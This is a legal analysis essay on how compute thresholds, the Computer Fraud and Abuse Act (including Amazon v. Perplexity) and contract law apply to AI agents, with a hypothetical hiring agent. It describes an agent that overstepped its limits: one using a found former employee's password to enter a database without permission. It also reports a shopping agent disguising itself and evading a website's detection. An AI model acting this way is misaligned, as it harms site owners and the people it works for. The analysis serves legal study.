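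Run-time computation can partly replace training, because a model can reason longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that uses more computation at run time. The second model would be far below every threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) made the same objection but noted that many of these techniques reach a plateau, after which more computation does not help. Laboratories were already finding ways around the plateaus. The paper proposed adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models given extra training to use run-time computation well.

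Teams of agents pose the same problem for compute thresholds that clusters posed for export controls. A company can run ten copies of a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations and assign some to plan, some to do the work and some to check it. A law that applies the threshold to each model separately treats the team the same as a single copy. As with clusters, a group of weaker models may not fully match a stronger one, but the threshold does not measure whether it does.

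Run-time computation is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest when models first reach a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

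The estimate covers the cost of running models, so it does not directly show that capable models need less training. For an agent, the money that bought one attempt at a task last year now buys roughly 13 attempts of the same quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye hold performance fixed, whereas Zhu's buyers moved to models that do more computing per task. The thresholds do not count that computing.

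Developers can also get more capability from less training by training a small model on the outputs of a large one or by fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

All this makes a training threshold harder to update than an export limit, which only ever needed to go up. Cheaper chips push more models over 10^25, including some that are no longer remarkable, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But there is also a reason to lower it, because better methods give models below 10^25 abilities that once took far more training. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and mentions both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency", but doesn't say which should prevail. The European Commission's published answers on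 the Act say that updates should keep the threshold on "the most advanced models". That suggests raising it and relying on something else to cover capable models below it.

### The defense of thresholds

The researcher Sara Hooker has called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted". Defenders of these thresholds can accept much of the criticism because they want to use them for a limited purpose.

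Compute is unusually easy to regulate. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that it can be measured and detected, that access to it can be denied, and that few companies make the chips. A regulator can check a developer's compute total against its hardware and running time without defining intelligence.

Developers also know early how much computing a model's training will take. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, training takes considerable planning, and developers allocate the computing in advance. A provider must notify the authorities within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Capability tests, by contrast, give their best evidence only once there is a model to test, which may be shortly before release.

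Finally, a threshold can serve as a first filter. Ansari criticizes thresholds but would keep them as a "pre-screen". Cavello and colleagues describe the EU figure as a way to capture specific large AI companies, and compare it to the threshold of 45 million monthly users that the EU's Digital Services Act uses to identify very large online platforms. That threshold helps the regulator decide which platforms to examine first, and is not meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

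This is a good defense of a threshold for the companies that train the largest models, but a much weaker one for agents that other companies build on smaller models. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

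### Annex XIII as a fallback

The EU AI Act already addresses this gap. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

The full list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its number of users. A model's reach counts as a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Point (e), which matters most for agents, covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within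 the AI Act?* says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation.

Annex XIII therefore supplements the compute threshold, which is quick to apply, with a slower judgment about capability. Access to tools is hard to judge because it is a property of the agent as much as of the model. One customer may use a model only to summarize documents, while another connects the same model to a bank account without telling the provider. The Commission has to make one decision about the model for all these uses, so it can reasonably consider how well the model handles tools in general, but it cannot classify each agent built with it.

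### The hiring agent's model

If the hiring agent runs on the 400-billion-parameter model, the EU presumption applies to that model in all three approval settings, because a recruiter's approval doesn't change how much compute was used to train it. The model's provider has the extra duties and must manage systemic risks, including those from autonomous capabilities and use in agents. The company with the warehouse vacancy has none of these duties, and they don't require the provider to check whether the company rejected 360 applicants fairly. The same model is below the threshold in California and New York.

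The company could switch to the 70-billion-parameter model, which might sort warehouse applications just as well. That model's provider would still have the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, but the model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. The extra duties would apply only if the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk. Fine-tuning it on the company's past hiring records would add too little compute to change this.

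Counting run-time computation would not bring the agent within a threshold either. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the smaller model processed 10,000 tokens for each of the 400 applicants and repeated this 100 times, it would perform about 5.6 × 10^19 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the number used to train it. A threshold low enough to cover this use would also cover a great deal of harmless office work. To regulate the rejections, a law has to be based on what the company uses the agent for, as the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems are.

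## Computer access law and the shopping agent in Amazon v. Perplexity

Compute thresholds put duties on a model's developer. When someone connects that model to a browser and sends it to another company's website, a much older American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), can apply. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. A company can also sue under the Act if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether an AI agent's developer violates the CFAA when the agent shops on a website whose owner has told the developer to stay out.

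### A definition that covers almost everything

The Act defines a computer as an "electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device" that performs logical, arithmetic or storage functions. It excludes automated typewriters and typesetters, portable hand-held calculators and other similar devices.

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984, with break-ins to large institutional machines in mind. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by the digital rights group in the Amazon case, recounts some of this history. A House committee believed that *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war, gave a realistic picture of what a personal computer could do. In 1986 a Senate report described a group of adolescents who had broken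 into the radiation records of 6,000 cancer patients. Typewriters and calculators also processed data by then, but Congress did not want to make unauthorized use of them a federal crime.

The exclusions did little to limit the definition as processors spread. In *United States v. Kramer* (2011), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a basic Motorola phone was a computer because it processed data and performed the functions listed in the definition. Kramer had pleaded guilty to taking a minor across state lines for sex, and had used the phone only to call and text her. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if the offender used a computer, and they use the CFAA's definition. The court accepted that a basic phone might not fit the everyday idea of a computer and that the definition covered a great many devices, but it left any correction to Congress or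 the Sentencing Commission.

The part of the Act that matters for websites applies to a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, and so practically every machine connected to the internet. The Act defines a computer by its capabilities, as the law on autodialers defines an autodialer. The computer definition has lasted much better, but only because so few capabilities are needed to meet it. It no longer excludes anything an agent is likely to use, so courts have had to find the law's limits in the words "access" and "authorization", which the Act does not define.

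### Who may lift the gate

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's accounts on several social networks onto one page. With its users' permission, it also used their Facebook accounts to send advertisements for itself. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block the company, but Power Ventures continued.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that once Facebook had objected, Power needed authorization both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank may eject the visitor despite the friend's permission. But the court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

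Five years later, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was entitled to use for work. The Court held 6–3 that this was not a CFAA crime, although it broke his department's rules. It called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it, regardless of purpose. The Court warned that the government's reading would have criminalized "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The justices left open whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or can also be a rule in a contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit added that a public web page has no gate.

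These decisions dealt with authorization. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) points out that hardly anyone disputed who had accessed the computers. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. That assumption is harder to make with an agent, because a user sets the task, a developer's model chooses the steps, and the software that carries them out may run on a third party's machine.

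### How Comet shops

Perplexity is an AI company, and Comet is its web browser. Comet works like Google Chrome but includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user wants something from Amazon, the process goes as follows:

1. The user logs in to Amazon through the browser. Amazon sends back a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the user on later visits. According to EFF, the password stays on the user's computer and never goes to Perplexity.
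2. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy an item. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's AI systems work out what to do next and return an instruction, for example to click on a particular product.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction inside the browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers thus choose the steps but never contact Amazon's servers. EFF told the Ninth Circuit that Comet is three systems on different computers, of which only the browser contacts Amazon. Three weeks later, News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group on the other side that represents over 2,200 American publishers, told the court that "the bot runs on Perplexity's servers". The judges preferred EFF's account and, as EFF later noted, wrote that its brief "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

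Browsers normally send websites a short label, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity declined to use one that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. Press Gazette reported that Amazon alleged the agent instead posed as an ordinary customer using Chrome, and that Amazon had told Perplexity's executives at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 to stop such covert access. When Amazon found a way to detect the agent, Perplexity released an update that evaded the detection, according to News/Media Alliance.

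In its cease-and-desist letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) also complained of worse service and weaker security. It said, for instance, that Comet did not let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way, and that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. The password complaint concerned what the terms permitted, so it is compatible with EFF's account of what the software did.

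### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case ends. She thought the question close but found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Courthouse News. She relied on *Power Ventures* and treated Amazon's objection as decisive. She barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected, according to Search Engine Land. Within days the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

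Amazon's main argument on appeal was that Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions while it is in areas that Amazon protects with a password, so the law should attribute the Assistant's actions to Perplexity. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without this being treated as a visit to the shop by Apple.

The News/Media Alliance supported Amazon, arguing mostly about authorization. It said customers cannot pass their access rights on to a company that the website has expressly shut out. It also said an agent that hides what it is to get past a block has no better claim to be authorized than a hacker with a stolen password. The group added that publishers need to distinguish people from software because advertisers pay for human readers. It accepted that merely viewing Amazon's public pages would not violate the Act,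 and that courts had sometimes applied the Act too broadly.

In support of Perplexity, EFF argued that Amazon's theory would let any website outlaw software that changes how people use it, including password managers and screen readers for blind users. EFF also described a long history of companies using the CFAA against price-comparison services. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also filed a brief for Perplexity.

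EFF's concern about screen readers is only partly persuasive. Amazon had singled out one company, warned it repeatedly and tried to block it, which websites rarely do to screen readers. But under Amazon's theory a website could have done so, and the screen reader's developer would then have faced a criminal statute.

### Why the Ninth Circuit reversed

On August 4, 2026, three judges set the injunction aside in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. They first found that the browser communicates directly with Amazon's computers but Perplexity itself does not. *Van Buren* had described access as entering a computer system or part of one, and by that description Perplexity's servers had not accessed Amazon's computers.

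The judges then considered whether Perplexity gains access by using the Assistant as its tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", Smith wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user is therefore the person who enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the court held that these activities "by themselves" do not amount to entry.

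The judges did not think *Power Ventures* prevented their conclusion, because that case had been mainly about authorization. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that they also compared the Assistant with a browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which passively collected data that Meta had already sent to its users. The Assistant did more than passively collect data, but the developer's servers did not contact the website in either case.

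Finally, the court applied the rule of lenity, resolving any ambiguity in the CFAA against liability. It did so even though Amazon was only seeking an injunction, because the same words govern civil suits and prosecutions. Amazon's reading could have made ordinary shoppers criminally liable for conspiring with Perplexity or aiding it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress intended this in a law against hacking.

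Treating the Assistant as a tool rules it out as the one accessing Amazon's computers, but leaves both the user and Perplexity as candidates. Both are persons under the statute, since "whoever" includes companies, as the opinion notes. The court chose the user because she starts the task and her browser makes the connection. But Perplexity's servers determine which link the Assistant clicks, and the user may never see the page in question. The rule of lenity supports the result better than the tool argument does, because a criminal statute ought to give clear warning and this one was written long before anyone could delegate shopping to software.

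The judges' reasoning is weakest on the California statute. That law also applies to someone who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include to "instruct" a computer or "cause input to" it. A company whose servers work out each click seems close to fitting that description. The judges acknowledged that the California definition is broader, but held that the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access, and gave the same answer. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak, partly because users would blame the Assistant for a poor shopping experience.

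On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. The lawsuit continues in San Francisco because the appeal concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far.

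### What the court left open

The opinion states, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, or whether Amazon had lost $5,000 or could win under tort law. They added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

The most important question the court left open is how much control over an agent would make its developer the one accessing the website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court declined to say whether more control could have that effect. The court also did not say how to measure control. A developer trains the model, writes its standing instructions, chooses its tools and may select every action, and all of this was already true of Perplexity.

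In the meantime, lawyers have concentrated on where the software runs. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. This advice is sensible after the ruling, but it implies that a developer might change its legal position by moving a program from one computer to another, even though the agent does the same thing to the website.

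### An agent on the developer's own machines

Many agents work differently from Comet. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, uses a virtual computer that runs on the provider's machines. If such an agent logs in to Amazon, those machines contact Amazon's servers, so the first step of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning does not help the provider. The case then looks much more like *Power Ventures*, and a developer that had received a letter like Amazon's would probably need Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

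The second step might still protect the developer. If the user accesses the website with the help of a tool, it is not obvious why the tool has to run on her own computer. The best support for this argument is a copyright case about television.

*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*, concerned a cable company's video recording service that needed no recorder in the home. When a customer pressed "record" on a remote control, the system stored a copy of the program on the company's hard drives. Television and film companies sued, arguing that Cablevision was making the copies. The Second Circuit held that the customers made them. It compared the company to a shop that lets people use its photocopiers. It also distinguished a request to a human employee, who chooses to operate the machine, from a command to a system that carries it out automatically.

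Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented at the end of McCarthy's post, uses *Cablevision* to teach students how unsettled such questions are. He saw the same problem in the Perplexity ruling. Under *Cablevision*'s reasoning, a company does not perform a machine's actions merely because it owns the machine. A customer who tells an agent only to buy a particular kettle is in much the same position as one who presses "record".

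The comparison between a shopping agent and Cablevision's recorder weakens as the user's instruction becomes vaguer. The recorder copied the program the customer had picked, but an agent told to find a good birthday present decides which shops to visit, which accounts to use and what to buy. It does more than obey, and in that respect it resembles the employee in the Second Circuit's example more than the photocopier. However, the employee is a person, and the Ninth Circuit has held that the agent is not.

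In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court reached a different result from *Cablevision*'s. Aereo streamed broadcast television from thousands of tiny antennas, each of which worked only when a subscriber asked for a program. The Court held, six to three, that Aereo itself performed the programs because its service closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976. A court that put a statute's purpose first in this way might find that a developer accesses a website even though the user clicked. Under the CFAA, though, reasoning from purpose has so far favored developers, because the Ninth Circuit regards the Act's aim as preventing break-ins.

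### An agent that starts by itself

Two kinds of unprompted activity need different treatment. Suppose a user tells her agent to buy coffee whenever the price falls below $10, and it does so a month later. Nobody prompted the purchase at the time, but she had decided on it in advance. If the agent runs in her browser, she is probably still the person who accesses the shop under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

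Suppose that the developer's servers tell thousands of users' browsers to visit their Amazon accounts overnight and collect prices for the developer's own research. Every connection still comes from a user's computer, so a test based on location would clear the developer. That would be a strange result, because no user asked for the visits and only the developer benefits. A court could avoid it by turning to the question of control, which the Ninth Circuit left open. Shumaker, another law firm, says that cases could come out differently if the provider starts the activity or if nobody has given a specific instruction.

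Wu would replace the location test with a test of whose task the agent was performing. A developer whose agent carries out a user's task would be presumed to share the user's authorization, wherever the agent runs. The developer would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes, as in the overnight price collection. Wu borrows the idea from agency law, under which an employer is liable for what an employee does on the job but not on a personal detour.

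This test fits the two examples better than one based on location, and a developer could not satisfy it just by moving its software. Its main difficulty is evidence, because a website's operator can see an agent's requests but not the instruction that produced them. Wu accepts that much of the proof would have to come from documents disclosed during a lawsuit. Motives can also be mixed, as when the agent buys the user's coffee and the developer keeps the price data. The test also gives very little weight to a website's refusal, which is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures* as long as that decision stands.

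### The hiring agent's log-ins

The hiring agent logs in to job sites with the company's own account and password. If it works through a browser on a recruiter's computer, the company is the one accessing the sites in all three approval settings, and its password gives it access. Some job sites may forbid AI agents in their terms of use. Ignoring that rule could be a breach of contract, and the site could close the account, but under *Power Ventures* it would not by itself violate the CFAA. The company could violate the CFAA if a site withdraws all permission in writing and the company lets the agent continue.

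If the company rents an agent that runs on a vendor's servers, a job site could send the letter to the vendor instead. The vendor would argue that it only supplies a tool. That argument would be stronger if a recruiter approved every action, because the recruiter would confirm each log-in much as Cablevision's customers pressed "record". If the recruiter approved only the final offer, or nothing, the vendor could point only to the company's original instruction to fill a job. The company might also be liable for the vendor's actions. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, the court in *Ryanair v. Booking* held that a party who directs, induces or controls someone else's CFAA violation may be liable for it.

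The approval setting matters most if the agent does something nobody intended. Suppose it finds a former employee's password in an old email and uses it to search a database of candidates that the company has no right to enter. The CFAA punishes only intentional access. If every action needs approval, a recruiter who saw whose password it was and confirmed the log-in would have the necessary intent. In the other two settings, no human knew about the log-in, and the agent cannot be the offender because it is not a person. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company meant the agent to log in this way. Closer supervision therefore increases the risk of liability here, whereas under the old test for autodialers, the law might not cover equipment if a human confirmed each call.

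## Electronic agents in contract law

When the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, it took a view that had been part of American contract law since 1999. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" and binds users to contracts formed through one. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Congress put a nearly identical definition into the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers electronic signatures and contracts.

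The drafters had online shops and automatic ordering in mind. In one of their examples, a car maker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and processes the shipment. No employee of either company knows about the sale when it happens. Courts traditionally look for an intention to agree on both sides, so a company that regretted such a sale could have argued that no one had agreed to it.

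### A definition based on the absence of review

Under UETA, an electronic agent is a computer program or other automated means, "used independently", that starts an action or responds to electronic records or performances, and does so "in whole or in part, without review or action by an individual".

This early definition is based on human oversight. The program needs no particular ability, so a script that reorders printer paper qualifies. A sophisticated system that negotiates a lease but leaves the decision to a manager may not qualify, at least for the final step.

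The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the E-SIGN Act, adds that the review or action must be absent "at the time of the action or response". If a manager approves a list of purchases on Monday and the program makes them on Thursday, the program is still an electronic agent under the federal text. UETA doesn't specify whether the Monday approval counts as review.

UETA confirms that electronic agents can form contracts. The official comments, which courts use as a guide to the Act, say that the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". They describe an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", so the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters' introduction adds that a machine's actions bind its user even if no human reviewed the transaction.

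The federal rule is more limited. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a contract is not invalid or unenforceable solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether the action is attributable depends on other law.

A company gains almost nothing by avoiding this definition. If an employee reviews and approves an order, the program may no longer be an electronic agent for that order, but the employee's approval binds the company under ordinary contract law. Because the company is bound either way, the parties have little reason to fight over how much review is enough. With autodialers, by contrast, one click per call could decide whether a company owed $500 for each call.

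### Software that acts autonomously

UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could perform only within its preset programming. But they thought it conceivable that, "within the useful life of this Act", programs would be able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, on computers that might learn from experience, modify their own instructions and devise new ones. If computers gained these abilities, the drafters wrote in their comment, courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

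The comment does not say which way courts should read the definition. The better reading is that it still covers software with this much freedom, though a company might argue that such software is no longer a tool and that its user should not have to honor every deal it makes. The Act's purpose was to make electronic contracts reliable, and its text never mentions preset programming. An AI agent that buys something without review is a computer program used independently, in the plain sense of those words. A court that follows *Wisconsin Central* can treat the agent as a new application of a fixed meaning, and the comment is unusually direct evidence that the drafters expected one.

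The drafters' explanation fits today's agents less well than their definition does. It is easy to say that a shop intended to sell a book at the price it typed into its own software. But if an agent chooses the supplier, quantity and price, the user may have intended little more than to get the job done.

### When the program makes the mistake

UETA has a special rule for errors that protects only humans. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. She can escape the contract if she promptly reports the error, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. If her own software orders 1,000, the comments call this a "system error" and generally leave it to the ordinary law of mistake. A consumer who delegates her shopping to an AI agent may therefore lose a protection she has when she types the order herself.

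The ordinary law of mistake depends on what people knew and believed, so it is difficult to apply if no person was present. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the most detailed judicial treatment of the problem.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed these orders. Over the next six days the supply of orders shrank. The exchange's software then wrongly classified two customers as unable to repay their loans and bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best available price.

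The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that set prices based on other traders' orders. He had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

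Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. The judges rejected this argument by four votes to one. Both programs had worked as written, so any mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not the terms of the sale. Even if the mistake did count, the majority said, Quoine would have to show that B2C2 knew of it, or should have known and had behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the majority asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had written the fallback price knowing, or in a position to know, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm, so B2C2 won on this point too.

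The majority needed a test like this because a company that is unaware of its contracts can never know of the other side's mistakes, as Low and Mik, two commentators it quoted, had pointed out. Without some substitute for that knowledge, any company could avoid this part of contract law by using an algorithm.

### Why the programmer's knowledge is a poor test for a learned model

The majority limited its approach to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes the trial judge, who had said that such programs have "no mind of their own" and compared them to a kitchen blender. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore law, explains that each step of a deterministic program results from a decision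 by its programmer. A system trained by machine learning may give different outputs for the same input.

The main difficulty is that no engineer chooses a language model's answers. This remains true even if a developer makes the answers far more repeatable by turning off the random element in the model's choice of words. By contrast, a program that picks a price at random is unpredictable, but its author knows the possible prices and why they are there. The test in *Quoine* works if a person chose the rule that produced the result, as Boonen had, and he could explain in court why he had picked the number 10.

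Suppose instead that a trading agent had learned in training that absurd offers pay well when a market is nearly empty. Nobody at the firm would have written the price or thought about who might accept it. The firm would easily pass the *Quoine* test and would again have the immunity that worried Low and Mik. It is also unclear who the programmer of an AI agent is. One company trains the model, another may connect it to tools, and a user gives it a goal in a sentence or two.

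The majority of the court said that courts should also consider what the person running the algorithm learned before the contract was formed. If a company notices that its agent profits from other people's errors and lets it continue, a court can hold that knowledge against the company. A company that never checks its agent will learn less, but the court also treated "shutting one's eyes to the obvious" as actual knowledge. That should cover a company that avoids looking at the records because it suspects what they contain.

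Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked how a human trader would have reacted on seeing the trades. B2C2 reacted the next morning with an email titled "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance thought a court could undo the trades because both sides recognized a fundamental mistake as soon as they saw it, and no third party had relied on the trades. Asia Law Network quotes his view that courts have to adapt the law to "the new world of algorithmic programmes" and AI.

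The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade without a final chance to review the terms, and that a court should not add one afterwards. This argument is strong for a fast exchange, where buyers may resell within seconds, but weaker if an agent has ordered office furniture that is still in the warehouse. Lord Mance's test also has a practical advantage for learned models, because nobody has to reconstruct what an engineer was thinking years earlier.

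### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) did not address the question of knowledge. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

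Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

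The decision does not bind other courts, and it rests on negligent misrepresentation, a claim for careless false statements, rather than on a contract that the chatbot made. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal did not need to know whether the software was deterministic, because the airline's duty was to take care over what it told customers.

### The UNCITRAL model law

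UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted the newest international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 and published it with a guide in 2025. The Model Law keeps the idea of missing human review but uses it differently. It defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person".

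This definition depends on whether a system can work without a human, whereas UETA's depends on how someone uses a program. The guide explains that the definition includes the word "necessary" so that human oversight alone does not exclude a system. A company therefore cannot change its agent's legal category by adding an approval button. The definition is extremely broad, as the autodialer definition was when "capacity" was read literally, but the breadth does little harm because the main consequence of meeting the definition is that a contract remains valid.

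UNCITRAL's text expressly covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Its drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might suggest that software has a will of its own. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on the user's state of mind, which might have depended on the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but left the matter to judges.

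Under an optional article, the other party may not rely on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This rule might have helped the buyers in *Quoine*, since a price 250 times the market rate strongly suggests that something has gone wrong. It also suits learned models because it depends on what the people trading expect, not on what the programmer intended.

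The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a Commonwealth text meant to make enactment easier. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies could put in their own contracts, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

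### California's AB 316

The UNCITRAL text also provides that using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from breaking the law. Similarly, California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defense that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm.

The rule applies at any level of human supervision, so a court does not have to decide how autonomous the system was. But AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A company that can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself may argue instead that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and in a case about a learned model, both arguments can rely on much of the same evidence.

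### The hiring agent's background checks

The hiring agent buys background checks from an online vendor. If the company requires no approval, or requires it only for the final offer, nobody reviews the purchase. In either case, the agent is an electronic agent under UETA and the E-SIGN Act, and the contract binds the company.

If a recruiter approves every action, the agent is probably not an electronic agent for this purchase. A recruiter who clicks without reading has still taken an "action", and the definition requires that there be neither review nor action. Arguably, the agent still acted "in part" without review, because it found the vendor and filled in the order. Either way, the recruiter's click binds the company. The sale is still an "automated transaction" under UETA if the vendor's website accepts orders without a human. Under the UNCITRAL definition, the agent is an automated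 system in all three settings.

The approval setting could matter if the order is wrong. Suppose the company wanted checks on four finalists, but the agent orders them for all 400 applicants at $30 each. The bill is $12,000, four times the hiring budget. If nobody reviewed the order, this is a system error, and the company has to rely on the law of mistake. It would probably lose, because the vendor has no reason to think 400 checks are too many. If the agent had ordered 400 checks on the same person, the vendor should have noticed, and the company would have a good argument under UNCITRAL's optional article.

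If a recruiter confirmed the order without noticing the number, the error is partly human, and UETA's special rule might apply. However, the rule protects "the individual", and it is unclear whether a company can use it for an employee's mistake. The rule does not apply if the vendor showed a confirmation screen. The company would also have to act before it received the reports, because under UETA's comments, access alone to information is a benefit that cannot be returned.

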